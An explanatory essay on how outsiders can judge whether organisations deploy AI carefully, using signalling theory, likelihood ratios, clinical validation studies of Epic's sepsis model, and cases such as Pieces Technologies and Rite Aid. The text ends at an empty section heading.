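# How Outsiders Can Judge Whether an Organisation Deploys AI Carefully

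## Why diligence is hard to see, and what makes a signal informative

Hospitals use artificial intelligence to read scans, employers use it to rank job applicants, and taxi companies use it to drive. Patients, applicants and passengers have to decide whether to trust these organisations, and so do investors, insurers, regulators and journalists, but hardly any of them can see how the organisations work inside. Economists have studied the general form of this problem since about 1970, mostly in markets for used cars, labour and insurance. There is very little research on organisations that use AI, so the theory from those older settings has to be applied with some care.

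A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A *developer* builds or trains the model or system. A hospital that licenses a scan reader is a deployer, and so is an employer that buys a tool for ranking CVs. A robotaxi operator that writes its own driving software is both a deployer and a developer, as is a laboratory that trains a chatbot and serves it to the public. An *outsider* is anyone who must judge a deployer without routine access to its internal records. Regulators are usually outsiders too, because although they can demand records, they do so for only a small share of the organisations they oversee.

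The outsider wants to judge *diligence*, the care a deployer takes to find, reduce and correct the harms its AI may cause. Diligence does not guarantee good outcomes, and a careless deployer can avoid bad ones for a long time through luck.

### What EU law asks of deployers

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for what it calls deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a deployer as any person, public authority, agency or other body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. The Act's closest term for a developer is *provider*, which is slightly broader. A bank that commissions a chatbot and launches it under its own name is a provider, even if nobody at the bank wrote any of the code.

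The main duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets them out. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in it. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system. It must report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. Employers must tell workers before they use a high-risk system at work.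 A deployer whose system helps make decisions about individuals must tell those individuals, for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk.

Few of these duties produce anything the public can see. The deployer keeps the logs and sends incident notices to the provider and the authorities. A job applicant would learn that a high-risk system was involved in the decision, but not whether anyone competent was overseeing it.

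The duties also do not bind anyone yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation from the European Parliament and Council, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education and credit assessment. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards and the national systems for checking compliance were late.

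The employer with the CV tool comes under the duties at the end of 2027, and the hospital follows in 2028 if its scan reader is a high-risk medical device. The robotaxi operator is mostly outside the Act's direct scope, because EU vehicle law governs its cars and will adopt corresponding requirements later. High-risk systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. For now, an outsider depends largely on what deployers choose to show.

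### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Judging deployers by what happens to people, rather than by what the deployers show, works badly for serious harms. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a careful hospital's AI scan reader contributes to a serious harm once in 100,000 uses, and a careless hospital's does so five times as often. Each hospital uses its system 2,000 times a year, or 6,000 times over three years, so the careful hospital should expect 0.06 serious harms in that period and the careless one 0.3. If the harms occur independently, the chance of having none is e^(−0.06), about 94%, for the careful hospital and e^(−0.3), about 74%, for the careless one. About three out of four careless hospitals would therefore have no serious harms on record after three years.

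Outcomes are more informative when an organisation uses AI often. A deployer with 200,000 uses a year should expect two serious harms a year if it is careful and ten if it is careless, and an outsider with accurate counts could usually tell the difference. Outcomes are therefore a better guide to the diligence of a large robotaxi fleet than to that of a clinic.

Many harms also come to light late. An AI tool that misses an early tumour on a scan does the damage long before anyone finds the tumour. If a ranking tool marks down older applicants, each receives an ordinary rejection letter, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares thousands of cases. By then the deployer may have replaced the model, so the record of harm describes a system no longer in use.

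Some harms also never come to light. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) points out that the United States has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures, and voluntary collections such as the AI Incident Database lack the authority and coverage to make up for it. The paper argues for a certification scheme, so a wide gap in reporting helps its case, but the gap is real. It adds that a firm that documents its system's weaknesses creates a record that regulators, plaintiffs and competitors can use against it, while a rival that writes down little avoids that risk.

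Hidden harms can make a record completely uninformative. If the careful hospital in the earlier example finds and discloses every harm, while the careless one, which hardly looks, discloses one in five, each hospital's public record has an expected 0.06 harms over three years. An outsider could not tell from these records which hospital is the careful one.

### When buyers cannot see quality

Suppose outsiders can neither observe care nor infer it from results. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic account of what happens next, using second-hand cars as its example. Sellers know whether their car is good or a "lemon", but buyers know only the average quality.

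In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to sell. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5 and a buyer will pay at most 0.75. If the price falls to 0.75, the better of the remaining cars leave the market, the average drops to 0.375, and buyers will pay only about 0.56. At any price p, the average quality on offer is p/2, which is worth 0.75p to a buyer. That is less than the price, so no car sells.

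Diligence plays the role here that quality plays in the car market. If patients cannot tell a careful hospital from a careless one, the careful hospital cannot recover what it spends on testing and oversight by charging more or attracting more patients. Unlike a car owner, who is stuck with the car's quality, a deployer can cut its spending on care, so the likely result is less diligence everywhere, with as much AI in use as before.

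Papakonstantinou and colleagues think that AI firms are already in this position. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 27% thought they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, and the survey is more about AI companies than deployers such as hospitals. But the respondents are professional outsiders with money at stake, and most did not think they could assess the risks well.

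Akerlof also listed institutions that arise to counter the problem. A guarantee moves the risk from buyer to seller. A brand name lets a disappointed buyer retaliate by not coming back. A licence shows that the holder has reached some level of proficiency. All of these have counterparts for AI deployers, but a brand name works only if buyers eventually find out about poor quality, which is doubtful when harms are rare and hidden.

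*Adverse selection*, another idea from the same paper, matters for every mark of trust. As insurers raise the price of medical cover for older people, the healthy drop out and those most certain to need treatment remain. Something similar can happen with any mark of trust that is easy to get. The deployers with the most to hide have the most to gain from it, so they may be the first to seek it.

### Signals that cost the careless more

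Even if outsiders cannot see how careful a deployer is, a careful deployer may be able to show it by doing something that a careless one would not find worth copying. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out when this succeeds, using the example of an employer who can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. Its critical assumption is that less productive applicants need more money, time or effort to get the same education. Without that assumption, all applicants would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma.

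In Spence's example, each worker in one group is worth 1 to the employer and each worker in the other is worth 2. Education doesn't affect their productivity, but a quantity y of it costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a threshold quantity, y*, and 1 to everybody else. Reaching the threshold therefore raises a worker's wage by 1. It costs a less productive worker y*, so they do it only if y* is less than 1. It costs a more productive worker y*/2, so they do it if y* is less than 2. A threshold between 1 and 2 separates the two groups perfectly. If it is below 1, both groups reach it, and if it is above 2, neither does.

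A *signal* can mean any observable fact that is more common among careful AI deployers than careless ones, or the reverse. A *costly signal* is more expensive or riskier for a careless deployer to send than for a careful one. *Local validation*, which means testing an AI system on data from the place and population where it will be used, is a plausible example. A hospital that has already run such a test only has to write up the counts to publish them, while one that has not must first do the study and risk an unfavourable result.

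Expense alone does not make a signal informative. An advertising campaign about responsible AI costs a careless company as much as it costs a careful one. Spence also noted that the cost of a signal can depend on one ability and not another. A large hospital group with a compliance department can produce paperwork cheaply, however carefully it uses AI on the wards. Paperwork may therefore distinguish large deployers from small ones but be weak evidence of care.

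The employer in Spence's model hires people, sees how they perform, and corrects any mistaken belief about what a diploma is worth. Outsiders judging AI deployers get very little of this feedback, for the same reasons that clean records are uninformative, so they could keep trusting a worthless signal for years.

### When silence is bad news

Some deployers send no signal. Economists argued around 1980 that outsiders should then assume the worst. Imagine ten hospitals with safety scores from 1 to 10, one at each score. Each knows its own score and can publish it for free but can't lie about it. If all of them stay silent, outsiders will assume each has the average score, 5.5, so the hospital with a 10 will publish. The average of the silent ones is now 5, so the hospital with a 9 publishes, and then the one with an 8. This continues until only the hospital with a 1 has nothing to gain by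 publishing, and outsiders can infer its score from its silence.

The argument needs every one of its assumptions, and real deployers break most of them:

- **The deployer may not have the information.** A hospital with a bad score can then hide among hospitals that never measured. This excuse is weaker for diligence than for quality, though, because a deployer that has not tested its system has already shown something about its care.
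- **Publishing may be costly.** The lawsuits and competitors that Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe give even a careful deployer a reason to keep quiet.
- **The deployer may not know what its audience wants.** Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, study this case. An employer might hesitate to publish how often managers overrule its ranking tool, since one reader would see vigilance in a high figure and another would see a bad tool.
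- **The best may not bother.** Bond and Zeng also describe a finding about restaurants: those with the highest hygiene ratings did not display them, while restaurants somewhat lower down did, to stand out from those below.
- **Outsiders may fail to draw the inference.** Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which one player held private information and could reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts. But without repeated feedback, many of the players on the other side were not suspicious enough of silence.

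The meaning of a deployer's silence also depends on what is missing. If a deployer could have published good news, such as a validation study, and didn't, that is a reason for suspicion. Missing bad news is harder to interpret, because outsiders who expect incidents to become public will be reassured when they see no incident reports, even though any deployer can achieve this by not filing them.

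Silence is most informative when the deployer almost certainly has the information, could easily release it, and has competitors who release theirs. An outsider can learn more by asking directly, because a refusal rules out the innocent explanation that nobody thought the matter worth publishing.

### Four sources of cost

The policy brief *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals about AI into four kinds, according to where the cost comes from. Its examples are governments and AI companies, so the deployers below are invented.

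*Tied hands* are public commitments that an organisation would suffer for breaking. An employer might promise its staff union, in a contract, to switch off the CV tool if the pass rates of men and women differ by more than a set amount. Making the promise does the employer little harm at the time, but an employer that expects to break it can expect to suffer later, provided that the union can see the pass rates.

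*Sunk costs* are paid at the start. A robotaxi operator that pays for a year of test driving with a human at the wheel before it sells its first ride will not get that money back, however it behaves later.

*Instalment costs* fall due in the future. A hospital could commit to having a radiologist re-read 200 randomly chosen scans every month for as long as it uses the AI tool. It would pay for this each month, and outsiders could check each time whether it had.

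The sender pays *reducible costs* up front but can earn them back, depending on what it does next. For example, a laboratory that serves its own chatbot might build a detailed system for tracing the cause of each harmful answer. The system saves a good deal of staff time if the laboratory investigates complaints seriously, but the money is wasted if it ignores them.

CSET calls a signal costly if the sender would lose something by backing down. Spence's condition is stricter, because it requires the signal to cost more for the worse type. Reducible costs fit Spence's condition best, since only the careful deployer gets its money back. Sunk costs fit it least well. A rich but careless robotaxi company can afford a year of test driving, so the spending distinguishes it from a careful company only if the careless one expects to gain less from the testing, for example because it doubts that its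 cars would do well.

### The likelihood ratio

All of this can be put into one number. The *likelihood ratio* of a signal is the chance of seeing it from a careful deployer divided by the chance of seeing it from a careless one. To update a judgement, multiply the odds by the ratio:

odds of care after the signal = odds of care before × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 does not change the outsider's judgement. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more the outsider learns.

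Suppose there are 200 deployers, half of them careful, and that 90% of the careful ones and 60% of the careless ones have a written AI policy. Careful deployers are then 1.5 times as likely as careless ones to have a policy. Of the 150 deployers with a policy, 90 are careful, so having one raises the probability that a deployer is careful from 50% to 60%. Only 10 of the 50 deployers without a policy are careful, so lacking one lowers the probability to 20%.

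Suppose that 50 of 100 careful deployers and 5 of 100 careless ones publish a local validation report with raw counts of the cases they tested and the cases the system got wrong. Of the 55 deployers with a report, 50 are careful, which is 91%. Of the 145 without one, 50 are also careful, so the absence of a report lowers the probability that a deployer is careful only from 50% to about 34%.

| Signal (invented figures) | Careful deployers showing it | Careless deployers showing it | Chance of care if present | Chance of care if absent |
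|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written AI policy | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Local validation report with raw counts | 50% | 5% | 91% | about 34% |

When a signal is easy to produce, it is informative mainly when it is missing, and the reverse is true of signals that are hard to produce. Almost any organisation can write a policy, so having one proves little, but an organisation without one is probably not managing the harder things either. A validation report is much harder to produce. Half of the careful deployers in the example do not publish one, perhaps because they are small or their lawyers advised against it, so an outsider who treats every organisation without a published report as careless will often be wrong.

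The three clean years in the hospital example have a ratio of 94/74, or about 1.3, which moves even odds to a 56% chance of care. On these figures, a clean record is slightly weaker evidence of care than a written policy. A record with at least one serious harm is more informative, and would lower the chance of care from 50% to about 18%.

The results depend on the outsider's starting estimate. If only one deployer in five is careful, the validation report raises the probability of care to 71% instead of 91%, and the policy raises it only to 27%. Ratios also change over time. Once a free template lets anyone produce a policy in a minute, 88% of careless deployers might have one, and even the absence of a policy would lower the chance of care only from 50% to 45%. An outsider with several signals cannot simply multiply their ratios if the same compliance office produced all of them.

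Nobody has measured these percentages for AI deployers, so an outsider has to estimate them, and three questions help. The first is how hard the signal would be for a careless deployer to fake, because the harder it is, the fewer careless deployers will show it. The second is who checks the signal, because any deployer can make a claim that nobody verifies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency alone cannot support well-founded trust in frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, partly because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential. The third question is whether the signal has predicted outcomes anywhere, among AI deployers if possible and otherwise in an older industry that has had time to record its failures.

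## Validation data from the place where the system is used

Local validation results are the most direct evidence of diligence a deployer can offer, because producing them is a large part of being diligent. Nearly all the research on local validation comes from American hospitals. Much of it concerns a single product that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail.

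### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health record software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model reads a patient's record every 15 minutes and produces a score from 0 to 100. The hospital's software alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

Epic's own tests had put the model's AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital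 between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, and the AUROC was 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Epic disputed the study. Part of the gap between Epic's results and the study's came from how each defined sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases by their billing codes. One of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but thought its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

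*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) mentions another weakness of the first version, which used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by reflecting that suspicion.

A later study of nine hospitals in one network found that the model was less accurate at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

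Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on the same 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four US health systems, all of which had done this retraining. The first version had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, depending on the site, and the second between 0.82 and 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version, so this time the vendor's figures held up fairly well. Conditions at the four sites still differed a good deal:

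| Health system | AUROC, second version | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Even with the right threshold, about seven in eight of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis. The Michigan figures also leave out 30% of the hospital's sepsis cases. Those patients met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, and the model gives no reliable score without one.

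Epic told the researchers that by August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. A patient group or an insurer can ask a hospital which version it runs. The first version performed reasonably well at one of the four sites, where it reached 0.84, but a hospital that still uses it and has never tested it has ignored a public warning since 2021.

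### What a careful test involves

*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) compares 29 published guides to governing AI in healthcare and identifies the steps that recur. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, followed most of these steps when it tested the second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the test.

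The deployer starts by writing down what the system is for and which of its errors would hurt someone. If the system detects sepsis, a missed case delays treatment, and a false alarm takes a nurse away from other patients. If it ranks CVs for an employer, the harmful errors would include rejecting qualified people, and rejecting them more often in one group than in another. An outsider can ask for this statement and should check that it was written before the test results came in, because a deployer that chooses its measure of success afterwards can choose a flattering one.

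It then runs the system silently, on live cases but without showing staff the output. Mass General Brigham's model scored every adult patient in nine hospitals every 15 minutes from March to August 2024, and clinicians saw none of the scores. Hiding the output matters because a clinician who sees an alert may order the tests and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, because the four health systems were already using the alerts.

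A silent run can also reveal that a system doesn't work at all. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model for spotting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development and 0.50 on live cases. The infants' ages and the proportion with the blockage on the left or the right had shifted, and the images came in a different format. After the developers corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent runs.

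The silent run should produce a protocol and a log with the dates, the software version, the number of cases and the reasons for excluding any. In England there may also be a more formal document called a "DCB0160 safety case", a hospital's written argument that it can use a piece of software safely. An outsider can request it by name. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a National Health Service project that used the results of a silent run to prepare one. Elsewhere it is worth asking what the silent run consisted of, because no formal guidance for silent trials exists, as *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) points out.

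To count errors, the deployer needs a *reference standard*, the best available account of what was true in each case. Dutta and colleagues used three common definitions of sepsis. For the same patients and scores, the AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under the one designed for public health surveillance. A hospital could therefore make its results look better by publishing only the 0.94.

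The method of counting can matter even more. At Emory, Wong, Currey and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.90 for the second version when each hospital visit counted once and 0.76 when each prediction counted. An outsider therefore needs to see the written definition of an error, with a note of who applied it and whether anybody checked the results by hand. Dutta and colleagues checked theirs against 35 randomly chosen patient records. An employer has a harder task, because its obvious reference standard is its managers' past hiring decisions, which may contain the same biases the employer is looking for.

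Results by subgroup come next, and the important subgroups are not always demographic. Under the research definition, Mass General Brigham's AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.92 for every racial group. But it was 0.92 for people who visited the emergency department and went home, and only 0.75 for those admitted from there to a ward. About two-thirds of cases were people who went home, so the overall figure of 0.89 mostly reflects how well the model did on patients who were unlikely to have sepsis. The table should give the number of cases in each group, because results from a small group are weak evidence. One racial category contained only 36 patients with sepsis.

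The deployer must also choose the score at which the system alerts staff. At a threshold of 9, Mass General Brigham's model would have caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 19% of the patients without sepsis, and staff would have had to assess about nine patients for every case they found. A hospital with few nurses might reasonably choose a higher threshold and miss more cases. The deployer should record the decision in a memo that gives the expected numbers of alerts and missed cases and names the person who accepted them.

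The deployer keeps measuring after launch. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each week of their test and saw no decline, but the test lasted only five and a half months. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that followed four models over two and a half years and 1.83 million records. The models' performance fell gradually, with the most noticeable decline at one year. An outsider can ask for the latest monitoring report and for the last decision based on such a report, such as changing a threshold or retraining a model. Many deployers may have little to show, since *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in routine practice.

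A careless deployer can easily imitate some of this by copying the vendor's figures into its own template, or by testing the system only once, on old records. A full set of documents is much harder to invent, because the dates, versions and case counts have to match across all of them. An outsider who receives the protocol, the subgroup table and a monitoring report can check in an afternoon whether they match, without any knowledge of machine learning.

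### How many hospitals test

The American Hospital Association began asking US hospitals about predictive models in its 2023 information technology survey. An analysis of that year's answers in *Health Affairs* covered 2,425 hospitals, according to EMARKETER's *Most US hospitals aren't testing their predictive AI models for bias*. Of these, 1,696 used predictive models, a share the researchers put at about 65% of US hospitals, as MedTech Dive reported. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

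The hospitals that tested were more likely to have high operating margins, to belong to a larger health system or to have built their own models, according to Healthcare Dive. Bielick and colleagues point out that local validation takes money, data analysts and enough patients, and that a small hospital may never see enough cases of rare conditions. They suggest that similar hospitals pool their data, or that a hospital use AI only for common conditions. An outsider can fairly ask a small rural hospital whether it has done either of these, but a large, profitable hospital group can't excuse a missing test by citing a lack of money, analysts or patients.

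The figures for 2024 are somewhat higher. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used answers from 2,174 hospitals. Among those with predictive models, 66% had tested most or all of them locally for accuracy and 53% for bias, and 53% monitored most or all of them after launch. Of these hospitals, 47% did all three and 33% did none. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) used the same survey but found 71% for accuracy, 57% for bias and 58% for monitoring. The two teams probably handled missing answers differently. On Huang and colleagues' figures, accuracy testing rose by eight percentage points in a year and bias testing by twelve.

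These numbers probably make the hospitals look more careful than they are. Each hospital reported on itself, and nobody checked the answers. Only about half of the hospitals responded in 2024, and although the researchers adjusted for differences in size, location and ownership, they could not adjust for how careful the hospitals were. Huang and colleagues also found that 17% of hospitals did not know who had developed their models, up from 1% the year before. An organisation that can't name the developer of its model is unlikely to have tested it properly, so a good first question for an outsider to ask is who developed the model.

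A hospital may also test some of its models and not others. ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office, reported that most hospitals had evaluated models for accuracy and bias, but fewer had evaluated all or most of their models. A hospital can therefore truthfully say "We validate our AI" after testing one model out of ten. An outsider could check the claim against a list of every model in use, with the date of its last local test.

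Nobody seems to have compared patients' outcomes at hospitals that test locally with those at hospitals that don't. Wong, Currey and colleagues measured how well the sepsis model predicts, not whether it saves lives. Evidence about patient outcomes is scarce even for the products themselves (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026). The case for treating local validation as a sign of diligence rests mainly on reasoning and on examples like Epic's.

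### Recalls of untested devices

The closest available evidence to outcome data is about manufacturers, not deployers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI medical devices through its 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The manufacturer does not have to test the device prospectively on people. Some manufacturers run a clinical study anyway, so their devices can be compared with the rest to see whether they do better.

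Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty (6.3%) had been recalled at least once, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. After adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

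A follow-up with a different method, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. Among the 903 devices studied, manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of those with a clinical study and 7.8% of those without one. But the recall rate was 12.1% for products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone, so the kind of device may explain some of the difference. After adjusting for this and other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems had a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it had none, with wide ranges around both estimates.

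Ren and colleagues' counts also give a rough likelihood ratio. Of the 860 devices without a recall, 492 (57%) had a clinical study, compared with 13 of the 43 recalled devices (30%). If recalls were a fair marker of carelessness, a study would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, enough to raise the probability that a manufacturer is careful from 50% to 66%. Recalls are a doubtful marker, though, because a manufacturer that watches its products closely will find more faults to correct.

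The quality of the study also matters. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) looked at the 13 recalled devices that had clinical studies and found that only one study gave results by sex and only two by age. A hospital that relies on a study without these breakdowns cannot tell whether the device works for its own patients.

### Checking a claimed error rate

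Vendors and deployers often advertise a very low error rate, and an outsider can test such a claim with arithmetic. Suppose the true rate is p and a reviewer checks n randomly chosen cases. If errors occur independently, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so if the reviewer finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n.

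| Cases checked, with no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

One error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two errors to about 6.3/n. If errors cluster, for example because one badly formatted record spoils a whole batch, the reviewer needs even more cases.

Pieces Technologies, a developer in Dallas, made such a claim about its software, which uses generative AI to summarise patients' records for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading statement in a summary. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General's Office announced a settlement and said its investigation had found the company's accuracy figures "likely inaccurate".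 Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had stated its accuracy correctly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* (2024). The company paid no penalty, and the settlement did not establish whether its figures were accurate.

By the 3/n rule, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 checked summaries without one severe error. If a clinician took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, this would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years for one full-time reviewer. Pieces said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, and an outsider would need to know how many of those a competent person checked. A company can reduce the work by having software screen every summary and people review only the ones it flags, but the claim then depends on how many severe errors the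 software misses, which somebody also has to measure. Even at exactly 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries, the 5.4 million would contain 54.

None of the four hospitals alone could have confirmed the vendor's claimed error rate of 1 in 100,000. If each had checked 1,000 summaries and found no errors, their combined results would only have shown that the rate was probably below 1 in 1,333. That result would still be worth publishing because it would describe their own patients, whereas a hospital that quotes 1 in 100,000 is only repeating its vendor's figure.

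The settlement requires the kind of information an outsider needs. When Pieces advertises a measure of accuracy, it must disclose what the measure means and how the company calculated it, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces can hire an independent auditor instead, as Fox notes in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. The terms last five years. A hospital can ask any other vendor for the same information before it signs a contract.

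### Rite Aid

Pieces was a developer. The fullest official account of a deployer that did not test is the complaint that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, filed against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition technology bought from vendors in hundreds of stores to spot people it had previously suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. When the system matched a shopper's face to a stored image, it alerted staff, who might follow the person, order them to leave or call the police.

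The FTC alleged that Rite Aid failed at almost every step of a careful test. Rite Aid did not check the system's accuracy before launch or ask its vendors whether they had. It let staff add blurred and badly lit images to the database, which made false matches more likely. It did not assess whether errors would fall more heavily on some groups, and the FTC said that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas. After launch, it did not track how often matches were wrong. In one five-day period the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single stored image, in more than 130 stores across the country. One person could not have been in all those stores, so counting the alerts would have revealed the errors.

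Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores, but it settled and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. No court tested the FTC's account, and a single case that ended badly cannot show how often untested systems cause harm. The case also shows how little an outsider could have learned at the time, since Rite Aid, according to the complaint, did not tell shoppers about the technology and discouraged its staff from mentioning it.

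### Signs of a weak report

An outsider who does obtain a validation report can look for a few common faults:

- There is no denominator. "99.9% accurate" could describe 1,000 cases or a million, and without the number the 3/n rule is useless. The report should also say how many cases the deployer left out, since Michigan's 30% would otherwise be invisible.
- All the data come from the vendor. Epic's figures for its first model were a poor guide to its performance at Michigan.
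- The report gives no date or system version. The two versions of the Epic model performed very differently on the same patients, and a result without a version number could belong to either.
- There are no results by subgroup. Mass General Brigham's 0.89 would then have hidden the 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department.
- The report gives an AUROC but no threshold. Readers can't work out from an AUROC how many cases the system will miss or how many false alarms staff will have to handle.

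Some of these faults are only careless writing. A deployer that did the work can usually supply a missing case count or version number within a few days, so it is worth asking before drawing a conclusion.

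## Incident reporting and candour after failures

Incident reports describe what went wrong after people came to depend on a system, whereas validation reports describe how it performed in a test. Many organisations already have to file incident reports, including hospitals, carmakers and, since January 2026, the largest AI laboratories in California. Outsiders can learn more about an organisation's diligence from how it behaves after a failure than from the number of reports it files, which is a poor guide.

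### Why a count misleads

An incident becomes a report only if somebody notices it and then decides to report it:

reports = true incidents × chance that someone notices each one × chance that they report it

Suppose two hypothetical deployers use the same AI tool equally often. Deployer A has 200 incidents in a year, notices 80% of them and reports 90% of those, so it files 144 reports. Deployer B has 400 incidents, notices 30% and reports 20% of those, so it files 24. B has twice as many incidents as A but one-sixth as many reports, so an outsider who prefers the deployer with fewer reports will choose the worse one.

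A careful deployer prevents some incidents, which lowers the number it reports, but it also looks for the rest and encourages staff to report them, which raises the number. A rise in a single deployer's reports is also ambiguous, because the system may be getting worse or staff may have started using the reporting form.

The middle term is probably smaller for AI errors than for other kinds, because AI errors are often hard to spot. For example, a false sentence in a patient summary reads like a true one.

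### Evidence from hospitals

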